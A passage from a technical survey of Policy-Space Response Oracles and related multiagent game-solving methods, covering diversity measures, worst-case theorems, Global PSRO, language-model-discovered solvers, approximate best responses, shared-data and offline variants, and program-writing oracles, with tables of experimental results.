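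*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* proposed a method called rectified Nash. Each policy with positive equilibrium probability gets its own new response, trained only against the equilibrium opponents that the policy beats or ties. The aim is to build on each policy's strengths and ignore its weaknesses. The paper also defines a measure called effective diversity, which adds up the winning margins between policies, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities.

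A later measure uses determinants. If $M$ is the payoff table and $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$, diversity is

$$\sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{1+\lambda_j}.$$

This diversity measure is the expected size of a random subset of the population, where subsets of policies with dissimilar payoff rows are more likely to be drawn. It is a sum of terms between 0 and 1, so it is roughly a count of the distinct patterns of wins and losses.

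A third method, from 2021, combines response diversity with behavioural diversity. Response diversity is the distance from the new policy's row to the gamescape. Behavioural diversity is the difference in how often the new policy and the current equilibrium mixture reach each situation and take each action there. So two policies with identical results can still count as different.

The table below shows the payoff-based measures for the A, B, C, D game, starting from A and B. Adding C completes the equilibrium, while adding D is useless.

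| Measure | A and B | After adding C | After adding D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective diversity | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Determinant measure | 1 | 1.93 | 2.00 |
| Distance of the new row from the gamescape | | 5.4 | 27.6 |
| Population exploitability | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

Two of the three diversity measures score D higher, because losing by 20 is very unlike anything A or B does. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that enlarging the gamescape can encourage a learner to lose on purpose. In practice the learner also gets a reward for winning, which limits the problem, but the two rewards need careful balancing.

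Yao and colleagues also prove that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability. Their counterexample is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 2 has the usual three moves and player 1 also has a stronger version of each. A strong move beats its ordinary version instead of tying with it, and otherwise wins and loses as usual. For example, strong rock beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. So far, player 1's population contains scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and player 2's contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two.

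Player 1 can now add one of two policies:

- Strong scissors gets the same results as ordinary scissors against everything in player 2's population, so the gamescape doesn't grow.
- An even mixture of rock and strong rock has a new pattern of results, so the gamescape grows.

Adding strong scissors brings population exploitability to 1/3, while adding the rock mixture leaves it at 2/5. Strong scissors is the better choice because it beats scissors, which is missing from the payoff table since player 2 has not found it yet.

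Their replacement measure compares the policies themselves. The policy hull is the set of all mixtures of the population's policies. Enlarging it can never raise population exploitability. The new policy $\pi$ maximises

$$u(\pi,\sigma) + \lambda \min_{\pi' \in \text{hull}} \mathbb{E}_s\big[\text{KL}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi'(s))\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the opponent's equilibrium mixture and $\lambda$ sets the weight on diversity. KL divergence measures how much two action distributions differ, and the average covers the situations $s$ that the learner reaches in play. Finding the nearest mixture exactly takes too long, so the program samples some mixtures from the hull and uses the closest one. Yao and colleagues prove that if exact solutions of this objective can no longer enlarge the hull, the population already contains an equilibrium.

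This guarantee is limited because adding any policy, even D, enlarges the hull or leaves it unchanged. The measure doesn't show which of two candidates lowers population exploitability more. In the A, B, C, D game, C and D are equally far from every mixture of A and B, so only the payoff term distinguishes them.

The new method still did well in experiments. In eight-card Goofspiel, it won 58% of its games against ordinary PSRO, 64% against rectified Nash and 63% against a version of PSRO that trains several responses in parallel. Rectified Nash won only 39% against ordinary PSRO. The new method also reached lower population exploitability than the other methods in Leduc poker and in a table of results among 888 StarCraft policies. The best value of $\lambda$ varied from game to game, and Yao and colleagues give no rule for choosing it.

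### A worst case for every payoff-based solver

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that any solver that uses only the meta-game can do badly. The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the payoff table into a mixture, including Nash, uniform mixing, alpha-Rank and projected replicator dynamics. For any such rule, any starting policy and any number $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ policies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all $N$ policies. This holds even if every payoff and best response is exact.

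The proof builds the game while PSRO runs on it. A simple version goes like this:

1. The solver computes a mixture over the current population. It can't take later policies into account, because their payoffs don't exist yet.
2. The builder adds a policy that beats every existing policy by the same margin $d$.
3. The margin must be larger than what any existing policy earns against the current mixture. This makes the new policy the best response.
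4. The margin must also be smaller than what the best response earned in each earlier round. Otherwise the new policy would have been the right answer in an earlier round, and PSRO would have found it then.
5. The process repeats until the game has $N$ policies.

The last policy beats all the others, so playing it is the equilibrium, and PSRO finds it last. Sometimes no margin meets both conditions because an existing policy already earns enough against the current mixture. PSRO then gets back a policy it already has. If this continues forever, PSRO never reaches an equilibrium, which is the theorem's other outcome.

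For example, suppose there are 100 policies, numbered 0 to 99. Policy 1 beats policy 0 by 1, policy 2 beats both earlier policies by 0.99, and the margin keeps falling by 0.01 until policy 99 beats all the others by 0.02. Starting from policy 0, a Nash solver always puts all its weight on the newest policy, and the best response is the next policy in the sequence. After 50 rounds, population exploitability is still 0.5. Uniform mixing gets stuck at about the same point if the population excludes duplicates, because the best response to the even mixture is then the newest policy, which is already in the population.

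No other mixture would be faster in this game. Against any mixture of policies 0 to $k$, policy $k+1$ earns more than any later policy, so PSRO can never skip a policy. PSRO also has to advance one step at a time in Zhang and Sandholm's number-picking game, whatever mixture it uses.

Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, using margins that differ between opponents. It gives games in which the chosen solver still has to add every policy, but a different solver reaches equilibrium within $S+2$ rounds, where $S$ is the number of policies in the equilibrium, so a single-policy equilibrium takes at most three rounds. In these games, the choice of training opponents does cause the delay. The faster solver is impractical because it needs the payoffs of the full game, but it shows how much the right mixture can reduce the number of rounds.

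These are worst cases, and each game is built to defeat one particular solver. They don't show that Nash or uniform mixing is slow in poker.

### Global PSRO

Global PSRO, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, trains several candidate policies and keeps the one that leaves the population with the lowest population exploitability. Anytime PSRO, an earlier method, also takes opponents outside the population into account when it chooses a mixture, but it trains against that one mixture without comparing alternatives. Each round of Global PSRO has an exploration phase and a selection phase:

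1. The program forms 16 mixtures over the current population. One is the meta-game's Nash equilibrium, and the other 15 are random.
2. It trains a single neural network to respond to all 16. The network takes the mixture as an input, so it produces 16 candidate policies.
3. For each candidate, the program estimates what population exploitability would be if that candidate joined. One algorithm adjusts a mixture over the enlarged population to make it harder to exploit, while a second shared network learns to exploit it.
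4. The program adds the candidate with the lowest corrected estimate. It also adds the exploiting policy that it trained against that candidate's mixture.
5. It measures the new payoffs and starts the next round.

The correction in step 4 compensates for weak exploiters. If a candidate gets almost no weight in its own mixture, the enlarged population's mixture is almost the same as the old one, so its exploitability should be too. A much lower estimate probably means that the exploiter trained badly. The program therefore tests the exploiter on the old mixture, measures how far it falls short of that mixture's known exploitability, and adds a share of that shortfall to the estimate. The share is larger when the candidate has less weight.

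Random mixtures are useful because a best response usually stays the same when the mixture changes slightly. The possible mixtures therefore divide into regions, each with its own best response. For mixtures of A and B, C is the best response when A's share is below 5/7, and B is the best response when it is above 5/7, so a random mixture has a 71% chance of leading to C.

With exact best responses, Global PSRO reaches an equilibrium in finitely many rounds whenever PSRO with its base solver does, as long as ties go to the base solver's candidate. For the hard games in the second theorem, Zhang and colleagues also limit the expected number of policies that Global PSRO has to add:

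$$\min\left\{2+\frac{2S}{1-(1-c)^{K-1}},\; N-1\right\}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of mixtures, and each random mixture has a chance of at least $c$ of leading to a given missing equilibrium policy. With one equilibrium policy and a very large $K$, the limit is four. With $K = 16$, it is about 16 if $c$ is 1%, but about 136 if $c$ is 0.1%, which is too large to be useful in a game with 100 policies.

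Small values of $c$ seem likely in large populations. With 50 policies, the chance that a uniformly random mixture puts more than 20% of its weight on any one policy is below one in a thousand. Almost all random mixtures are therefore fairly even, so they may lead to similar responses.

The experiments covered Kuhn poker (a three-card game), Liar's Dice, Leduc poker, and Goofspiel with 5 and 13 cards. Every method had the same number of simulated moves, including those that Global PSRO spent on estimating population exploitability. Its 16 candidates together got the same training budget that ordinary PSRO gives to one response. These are the average results over four runs of 13-card Goofspiel:

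| Method | Population exploitability after 19.2 million moves | After 38.4 million | After 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL with alpha-Rank | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.132 |
| Yao and colleagues' method with uniform mixing | 0.554 | 0.341 | 0.149 |
| PSRO with alpha-Rank | 0.459 | 0.292 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with Nash | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.193 |
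| PSRO with uniform mixing | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.569 | 0.366 |

NeuPL stores the whole population in one shared network, so comparing Global PSRO with it tests whether Global PSRO's advantage comes merely from sharing a network. NeuPL led at first, but Global PSRO soon overtook it. Global PSRO did better with a quarter of the budget than PSRO with Nash did by the end. Uniform mixing again led Nash early, at 19.2 million moves, but finished slightly behind it.

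These scores are noisy estimates because the game is too large to compute them exactly. Global PSRO's estimate rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million moves, even though true population exploitability can't rise. Its final lead over NeuPL, 0.046 against 0.132, is about three times as large as that error.

Global PSRO also had the lowest population exploitability in Liar's Dice, Leduc poker and five-card Goofspiel. In Kuhn poker, PSRO with Nash could do slightly better. Zhang and colleagues explain that in such a small game the meta-game soon resembles the full game, so there is little to gain from considering strategies outside the meta-game.

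When parts of the method were removed or replaced, the two changes that hurt performance most were training only against the Nash mixture and picking among the 16 candidates at random. Generating varied candidates is therefore not enough without a good way to choose between them. Replacing the estimates of population exploitability with exact values helped only modestly, so the estimates seem accurate enough. The method currently applies only to two-player zero-sum games, where population exploitability can be conveniently written as a problem in which one side picks a mixture and the other picks the response that exploits it most.

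### SHOR-PSRO: a solver written by a language model

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (February 2026), Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the search for a better solver. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and keeps the versions that score well. The search started from uniform mixing and could change the training solver and the evaluation solver separately. They scored each version by its exploitability after 100 rounds of PSRO on four small games.

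The result was SHOR-PSRO, short for Smoothed Hybrid Optimistic Regret. Its core is a form of regret matching, in which each policy's probability is proportional to how well it has done so far, and policies with below-average records get none. To compute a training mixture, the solver repeats these steps at least 1,000 times for each player:

1. It calculates what each policy earns against the opponent's current mixture and subtracts the average over the population.
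2. It extrapolates from the last two results, on the assumption that recent changes will continue. This is the "optimistic" part.
3. It adds a small bonus for policies with low probability and rescales the numbers so that the largest is 1.
4. It adds them to running totals, resets negative totals to zero and converts the totals to probabilities.
5. It blends in a second mixture that heavily favours whichever policy is currently earning the most. The share of this second mixture falls from 30% to 5% over the first 75 rounds of PSRO.

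The training solver returns the average of all these mixtures. The evaluation solver runs longer, drops the bonus, blends in only 1% of the second mixture and returns the last mixture.

Li and colleagues tested SHOR-PSRO on 18 versions of poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, Colonel Blotto and Battleship, including the four training games. They compared it with uniform mixing, Nash, alpha-Rank, projected replicator dynamics and ordinary regret matching. SHOR-PSRO finished in the top three on every game and had the lowest exploitability on 12.

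SHOR-PSRO had its own evaluation solver, so by the standard of Wang and colleagues, the ranking alone can't show whether it found better policies or only chose better final mixtures. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by using the evaluation solver for training as well. Exploitability on the 14 new games rose about 3.5-fold, so the training mixture does matter. Using the averaged training solver for both training and evaluation worked slightly better than the original pair of solvers.

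Much of the program was unnecessary. Removing the regret-matching core raised exploitability on the new games about 18-fold, but removing the blend or the gradual schedules lowered it slightly. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a much shorter solver, PM-PSRO (Projection Matching). It subtracts the average payoff, runs regret matching on the result and returns the average mixture, taking more steps as the population grows. On the new games, its exploitability was typically about 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's.

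However, PM-PSRO doesn't always find an equilibrium of the meta-game. With a population of A, B, C and D, it settles near 36% A, 24% B and 40% C, while the equilibrium is 71% A, 14% B and 14% C. D loses so heavily that the other three all do well compared with the average, and their totals grow at similar rates. A broad mixture like this may be a good training target, but as a final strategy it loses 0.82 per game to C. Li and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for either solver. Zhang and colleagues' worst-case theorem also applies to both, since both solvers calculate their mixtures from only the payoff table and its size.

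The tests also used exact payoffs and exact best responses, which limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 distinguishable situations. This exactness isolates the effect of the solver, but it is unclear how well either solver works with noisy payoff tables and imperfectly trained policies. AlphaEvolve's search ran only once, so another run might not find the same core.

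## How is a best response trained, and what if it is only approximate?

PSRO can train each new policy with ordinary reinforcement learning because the opponents stay fixed in the meantime. To the learner, opponents who never change are part of the environment, like the shuffle of the cards. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, put this as a formula. Let $q(b\mid s)$ be the probability that the opponents' mixture produces actions $b$ in situation $s$, and let $P$ give the game's own transition probabilities. The learner's chance $\tilde P$ of getting from $s$ to $s'$ by taking action $a$ is then

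$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{b} P(s'\mid s,a,b)\;q(b\mid s).$$

The learner's rewards are averaged over the opponents' actions in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard problem in single-agent reinforcement learning, and any optimal policy for it is a best response to the mixture.

The program draws one policy for the opponent before each game, keeps it for the whole game and doesn't tell the learner which one it drew. The opponent's earlier moves are therefore clues to its later ones, so the situation $s$ has to include everything the learner has seen so far. Suppose the learner plays 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who is equally likely to be "always rock" or "always paper". Without memory, it can do no better than throw paper every time, which wins 500 throws on average. If it remembers the first throw, it can throw paper first and then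 win the other 999, for an average of 999.5 wins. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if players remember everything they have seen and done, drawing one policy per game is equivalent to randomising at every move with probabilities that depend on the history.

### What does an approximate response guarantee?

Suppose the oracle's responses always earn within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible payoff against the other players' current mixtures. If a player's response earns no more than that player's own current mixture, then the player cannot gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching to any policy in the full game. If this holds for every player, exploitability is at most $\varepsilon$ and the run can stop.

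Errors in the payoff table add to this. Let $e$ be the largest error in the table, and suppose player $i$'s response $r$ is already in the population. The earlier bound on table errors says that $r$ can't earn more than $2e$ above the equilibrium mixture, so

$$\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i,\sigma_{-i}) \;\le\; u_i(r,\sigma_{-i})+\varepsilon \;\le\; u_i(\sigma)+2e+\varepsilon.$$

In a large game, nobody knows $\varepsilon$. A program usually stops training when the learner's results level off, but Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) point out in *NeuPL* that there is no efficient way to tell a true best response from a merely good one that has stalled for a while. The trained response's gain is therefore only a lower bound on the best response's gain. If the learner in round 2 of the A, B, C run got stuck on a policy that ties with B, the run would end with exploitability 5, and the guarantee would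 still hold, but with $\varepsilon = 5$.

Even an exact oracle can miss an improvement if it trains against the wrong opponents. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, show this for rectified Nash, which trains each policy's response only against equilibrium opponents that the policy beats or ties. They add a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the others by 2/5. Once the population holds rock, paper and scissors, rock's response trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 1/2 against that mixture and the fourth move only 2/5, so the oracle returns rock. The same happens for paper and scissors, so the run stops without finding the fourth move, even though the equilibrium is to always play it. Ordinary PSRO would find the fourth move because it trains against the even mixture of all three, where that move earns 2/5 and no other earns more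 than 0.

Training a best response more than once reduces the chance of missing an improvement. For games too large to solve exactly, Bighashdel and colleagues estimated exploitability by training three responses from different random starting weights, with twice the usual number of games, and keeping the best. This estimate is still a lower bound on the true exploitability.

A response can be useful without being the best one. McAleer and colleagues prove that in a symmetric zero-sum game, if the population lacks some policy that a full-game equilibrium uses, at least one such missing policy doesn't lose to the current meta-game equilibrium. This is because the full-game equilibrium doesn't lose to any policy, while those of its policies already in the population can't beat the meta-game equilibrium. The missing policies must therefore at least break even on average against the meta-game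 equilibrium. An oracle guaranteed only to find a policy that doesn't lose could return one of them, but it might return a different policy instead.

### How can training cost less?

Ordinary PSRO trains its policies one after another, and each new network may have to learn the game's basic skills from scratch. Lanctot and colleagues addressed both problems in 2017 with Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, which fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once. Each policy occupies a level and trains against a mixture of slightly outdated copies of the policies at lower levels.

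McAleer and colleagues found two faults in this design. It needs a separate worker for every policy in the final population, which could mean hundreds for a large game. No policy ever stops training, so a small change at a low level alters the target of every level above. In small random games, the design rarely came close to equilibrium, even with exact best responses.

Their own method, Pipeline PSRO, divides the population into fixed policies and a smaller number of active ones:

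1. The lowest active policy trains against the equilibrium of the fixed policies.
2. Each higher active policy trains against the equilibrium of the fixed policies and the active ones below it. The program recomputes these equilibria from time to time.
3. When the lowest active policy stops improving by more than a set amount in a set time, the program fixes it permanently.
4. The next policy up becomes the lowest, and a new one starts at the top.

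The lowest level always does what ordinary PSRO would do next, so Pipeline PSRO keeps the same convergence guarantee. The higher levels speed up training. In the A, B, C game with A fixed, the lowest worker would learn B while the worker above it adapted to the unfinished B, giving that second worker a head start on C. Training against the unfinished B helps less than the same amount of training against the finished B, so McAleer and colleagues expect ten workers to give less than a tenfold speed-up. In 2020 the method beat every existing program at Barrage Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree of roughly $10^{50}$ positions.

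Parallel training takes less time but doesn't reduce the number of games needed. To do that, a learner has to reuse earlier training. The simplest option is to start the new network from a copy of an earlier one. The copy already has the basic skills, but it may stay too close to its old way of playing. A 2023 method by Smith, Anthony and Wellman trains a value function against each opponent separately, then mixes the value functions to build a response to any mixture of those opponents.

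NeuPL (Neural Population Learning) puts the whole population in a single network. The network takes an opponent mixture as an extra input and plays a different policy for each mixture. Skills learned for one policy are available to all the others. All policies keep training, so one that stalled early can still improve later.

The user sets a maximum number of policies, but the population starts with fewer distinct ones. Two slots with the same opponent mixture are the same policy, because the network receives the same input for both. In the A, B, C game, every slot after the first would begin by training against A. Once they had learned B, and B had entered the equilibrium, the third slot would get a new opponent mixture and begin to learn C. Liu and colleagues prove that NeuPL converges to a Nash equilibrium if it has enough slots, a suitable solver and a training step that reliably reaches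 best responses. In their experiments, NeuPL found policies that beat strong opponents that comparable learners, trained separately, could not exploit.

The drawback is that the payoff table is never final, because every policy can keep changing. Liu and colleagues train a second network to predict the payoffs instead of replaying all the pairings, so the equilibrium depends on one more approximation.

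A successor, Simplex-NeuPL, also trains on mixtures drawn at random from all possible mixtures of the population. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, this makes the network more robust, and the aim is a single network that responds well to any mixture.

### Joint Experience Best Response

PSRO normally runs separate training games for each player and uses them only to train that player's response. Joint Experience Best Response has all players play their current meta-strategies, records the games, and computes every player's response from the same recordings. This halves the number of training games with two players and would cut it by nine tenths with ten. These counts exclude the games needed to fill the payoff table.

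The drawback is that the recordings show only what the current mixtures do, and a best response often does something else. In the A, B, C game, an extreme case, both players choose B every time in round 2, so the data contain no information about C. The problem is less severe in most games, because a new policy can recombine moves that old policies have made in different situations. But some situations will still be rare or absent from the data, and a learner that can't play new games may badly overestimate the value of an untried move in them.

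Bighashdel and colleagues test three remedies.

The conservative version counts how often each move occurs in each situation in the data. If a move's count is below a chosen threshold, the new policy must give it the same probability as the old mixture did. The new policy should do no worse than the old mixture, apart from estimation error, but it can't exploit a weakness that the data barely cover. Failing to find an improvement is therefore only weak evidence that the players are at equilibrium.

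In the exploration version, every player in the recorded games follows the meta-strategy with probability $1-\delta$ at each move and an exploration policy with probability $\delta$. The exploration policy either picks moves uniformly at random or, in what Bighashdel and colleagues call targeted exploration, uses the best response that the player is currently learning.

The hybrid version uses shared data in most rounds and returns to separate training in every $k$-th round.

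Exploration means that each player responds to a slightly wrong opponent. Bighashdel and colleagues prove that in a two-player zero-sum game, if each response is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal against the altered opponent, the final mixture is an $(\varepsilon + 2R\delta)$-equilibrium, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs and $\delta$ is the probability of exploring. However, the proof seems to apply to a player who decides once per game whether to explore. In the method, the player decides at every move, so the chance of at least one exploratory move in $T$ moves is $1-(1-\delta)^T$, which is 34% for $\delta = 0.1$ and $T = 4$. A safe bound would replace $\delta$ with this larger probability.

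The theorem gives no useful bound at the settings that worked best, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments. Targeted exploration used $\delta = 0.5$, which makes the error term $2R \times 0.5 = R$, and no player can ever gain more than $R$ by deviating.

These covered two poker games, with 100 rounds and 10,000 training games per response, averaged over three runs. In Kuhn poker, which is small enough for the data to cover every situation, plain data sharing did almost as well as PSRO. In Leduc poker it stalled while PSRO kept improving. All the remedies helped, but to different degrees:

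| Method in Leduc poker | Training games, in millions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO with separate training | 2.0 | lowest exploitability |
| Shared data, no remedy | 1.0 | stalls early |
| Shared data, conservative | 1.0 | better than no remedy, well behind PSRO |
| Shared data, random exploration | 1.0 | moderate gain at $\delta = 0.1$, harmful above 0.4 |
| Shared data, targeted exploration | 1.0 | close to PSRO |
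| Targeted exploration, separate training every tenth round | 1.1 | about equal to PSRO |

The conservative version did poorly even though Bighashdel and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by trying thresholds from 0 to 50 in every round and keeping whichever worked best. Targeted exploration also improved faster than PSRO in the early rounds. They say this is because half of each opponent's moves come from the policy that the opponent is about to add, so the learner prepares for the next round's opponent as well as the current one.

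In three simulated chasing and pushing games with continuous movement, targeted exploration again performed about as well as PSRO, and plain sharing did worse. Those comparisons rely on exploitability estimates from trained responses.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes no new games can be played, for example when the only data are records of past negotiations. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) adapts PSRO to this case with a method called COffeE-PSRO. The data can't confirm that a mixture is an equilibrium unless they also cover what would happen if a player deviated, so COffeE-PSRO looks for mixtures that seem close to equilibrium and whose payoffs are well supported by the data.

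It first trains several neural networks to predict how the game unfolds and what each player earns. Together these networks replace the simulator. In situations like those in the data they tend to agree, and elsewhere they tend to differ, so the method uses the largest disagreement between any two of them as its measure of uncertainty, $\rho$. A new policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \bar r_i(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,\rho(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

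where $\bar r_i$ is the average predicted reward and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for uncertainty.

This keeps the learner's own play near the data but doesn't cover the opponent's deviations. So in a fraction $\alpha$ of training games, the opponent moves at random and the learner ignores rewards and tries only to keep $\rho$ low. This favours policies that lead to familiar situations even when the opponent replies unusually. $\alpha$ falls to zero over the run.

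The solver, a version of replicator dynamics called R2D, also accounts for uncertainty. For each policy, it compares the most the player might gain by switching to it with the most the player might then lose by not having chosen a different one. Each estimate combines the highest prediction for one option with the lowest for the other. The policy becomes more common if the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Nguyen and Wellman do not prove that this process converges.

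The test game has two players bargain over a pool of items, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other. Some datasets came from random play and others from a mixture of five equilibria found earlier with a simulator. The method was compared with a version of PSRO that treats its learned model as exact, and with the same version after its solution was partly blended with an imitation of the players in the data. The table shows how much a player could gain by deviating in the real game, averaged over ten runs. All three methods used R2D to choose their final mixture.

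| Dataset | COffeE-PSRO | Learned model only | Model plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 games of random play | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 1,000 games of random play | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000 games of random play | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
| 500 games of equilibrium play | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 games of equilibrium play | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000 games of equilibrium play | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |

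COffeE-PSRO had the best average on four of the six datasets. Its lead over the plain model was statistically significant on all three random-play datasets but on none of the equilibrium ones, so caution seems to matter most when the data are poor. With only 500 random games, though, simple imitation did slightly better, possibly because there was too little data to tell where caution was needed.

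Imitation did worst on the equilibrium data. This can happen because, outside zero-sum games, a mix of several equilibria need not be an equilibrium. Suppose two people earn 2 each if they meet at the station, 1 each if they meet at the park and nothing if they miss each other. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium, but if one person picks each place half the time, the other does strictly better by always going to the station.

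Too much caution was also harmful. On the dataset of 1,000 random games, raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 6 increased the possible gain from deviating from 2.12 to 3.75, because the learner avoided useful policies along with uncertain ones. Nguyen and Wellman chose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ by measuring results in the real game, which isn't possible with only the dataset. They kept the same settings for the other datasets, but they tested only one game, and the right penalty probably depends on the scale of the game's rewards.

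### Oracles that write programs

Code-Space Response Oracles, by Hennes and colleagues, compares three ways of using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the oracle. In the first, the model writes one program, which is accepted as written. In the second, called linear refinement, the program plays against the current mixture, and if it loses on average, the model revises it, up to ten times. The third uses AlphaEvolve to edit and select many programs in parallel.

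They ran 20 rounds of each on matches of 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors. Random throwing is an equilibrium of this game and breaks even on average against every opponent, so it can't exploit weak ones. The test opponents were 43 hand-written programs, mostly entries to international competitions. The overall score below is the average result minus the largest loss to any one opponent.

| Method | Average result | Loss to worst opponent | Overall score |
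|---|---|---|---|
| Linear refinement, given opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Single attempt, given descriptions | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B choosing each throw | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B choosing each throw | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |

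All three versions did far better than PSRO with neural networks, but that is a weak baseline, since random throwing would average about 0. The stronger baselines scored higher than linear refinement, but two of them call a language model for every throw, or 1,000 times a match, while a finished program needs no further calls. The largest loss to any of the 43 opponents is only a lower bound on exploitability, because a purpose-built opponent could win by more.

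AlphaEvolve, the most thorough search, had the lowest overall score of the three. Hennes and colleagues explain that it did what PSRO requires of an oracle by finding programs that do well against the equilibrium mixture, which gives little weight to weak opponents. The test, however, gives higher scores for exploiting weak opponents. In repeated Leduc poker AlphaEvolve came first, with an average result of 49.3 and a worst loss of 4.4, but there were only three test opponents.

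Results also depended on which opponents the language model's prompt included. Including the five most probable opponents in the equilibrium usually worked better than including only those above a minimum probability. According to Hennes and colleagues, a likely reason is that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest policy, as it did with B in round 2 of the A, B, C run. The prompt then includes only one opponent, and the model writes a program that beats it but does badly against others. Including five gives the prompt more variety, although the refinement step still scores each program against the equilibrium alone. With no information about opponents, a single attempt averaged 135.3 but lost 614.2 to the opponent it did worst against.

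People can read the resulting programs. The best one for rock-paper-scissors runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw and gives by far the most weight to those that have been right recently. It would have placed between second and third in the original competition. Like the learner with memory at the start of this section, it works out from the opponent's moves which opponent it is facing. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the language model had probably read about rock-paper-scissors strategies in training, so these results may not carry over to unfamiliar games.

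### Evolving programs against their test problems

The opponent can also be a program that generates problems. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the design of optimisation methods as a zero-sum game. One player writes solvers, such as rules for packing items into bins, and the other writes generators that produce hard problems. The payoff is the percentage by which the solver's answer is worse than a reference answer, which the first player tries to minimise and the second tries to maximise.

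The method, ASRO, runs eight rounds of the usual loop. In each round, it computes an equilibrium over the solvers and generators found so far, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, evolves a new program for each side against the other side's equilibrium mixture. Each search after the first starts from the programs remaining from the previous search. To keep the early rounds stable, 30% to 40% of the training problems always come from a simple standard generator.

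Ke and colleagues compared ASRO with Evolution of Heuristics, which uses the same program search but trains only on problems from the standard generator. These are the average gaps on public test problems:

| Test problems | Fixed training problems | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, hard set, items in random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Bin packing, hard set, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
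| Shortest tour, up to 200 cities | 0.77% | 0.21% |
| Shortest tour, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Delivery routes, largest and most varied set | 25.71% | 13.65% |

ASRO was also better on new problems from the standard generator, so its robustness didn't make it worse there. It was still better when both methods had the same running time. On the tour problems, a version that kept only the latest solver and generator improved on fixed training but did worse than ASRO, which suggests that the older programs and the equilibrium weights both help.

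The payoffs in this meta-game are very rough because each entry averages only two to five problems, depending on the task. All solvers face the same problems, though, which makes comparisons between them fairer. The reference answers also introduce error, because for some bin-packing problems the reference is a theoretical lower bound that may be impossible to reach. A generator can then score well by producing problems for which the bound is loose, even if the solver packs the bins optimally.

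## Does every addition bring the population closer to equilibrium?

Adding a policy cannot worsen the best mixture available to the population, but the solver may choose a worse mixture than before, and the newest policy may play worse than the previous one.

All three diverged in round 2 of the A, B, C run. Adding B lowered population exploitability but made double oracle's mixture more exploitable. The next policy, C, beats B but loses to A. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* that a best response to fixed opponents may lose its strength once those opponents change their play.

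### Why population exploitability can't rise

Let $g_i(\sigma_i)$ be what player $i$'s mixture earns against the worst opponent in the full game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the best response to player 1's mixture earns $-g_1(\sigma_1)$, and the best response to player 2's earns $-g_2(\sigma_2)$. The players' current payoffs cancel, so

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = -\tfrac12\big[g_1(\sigma_1)+g_2(\sigma_2)\big].$$

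Each player's mixture affects only one of the two terms. The least exploitable pair of mixtures therefore maximises each term separately:

$$\text{PE}(\Pi) = -\tfrac12\,[G_1+G_2], \qquad G_i=\max_{\sigma_i\in\Delta(\Pi_i)} g_i(\sigma_i).$$

Adding a policy for player 1 enlarges the set of mixtures in the first maximum. It doesn't change the value of any old mixture, because $g_1$ already accounts for every opponent in the full game. So neither $G_1$ nor $G_2$ can fall, and population exploitability can't rise.

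This holds for any new policy, however bad, as long as the program keeps all the old ones. It doesn't hold for the restricted equilibrium, because the solver tests it only against opponents in the population, which changes with every addition.

### Choosing the least exploitable mixture

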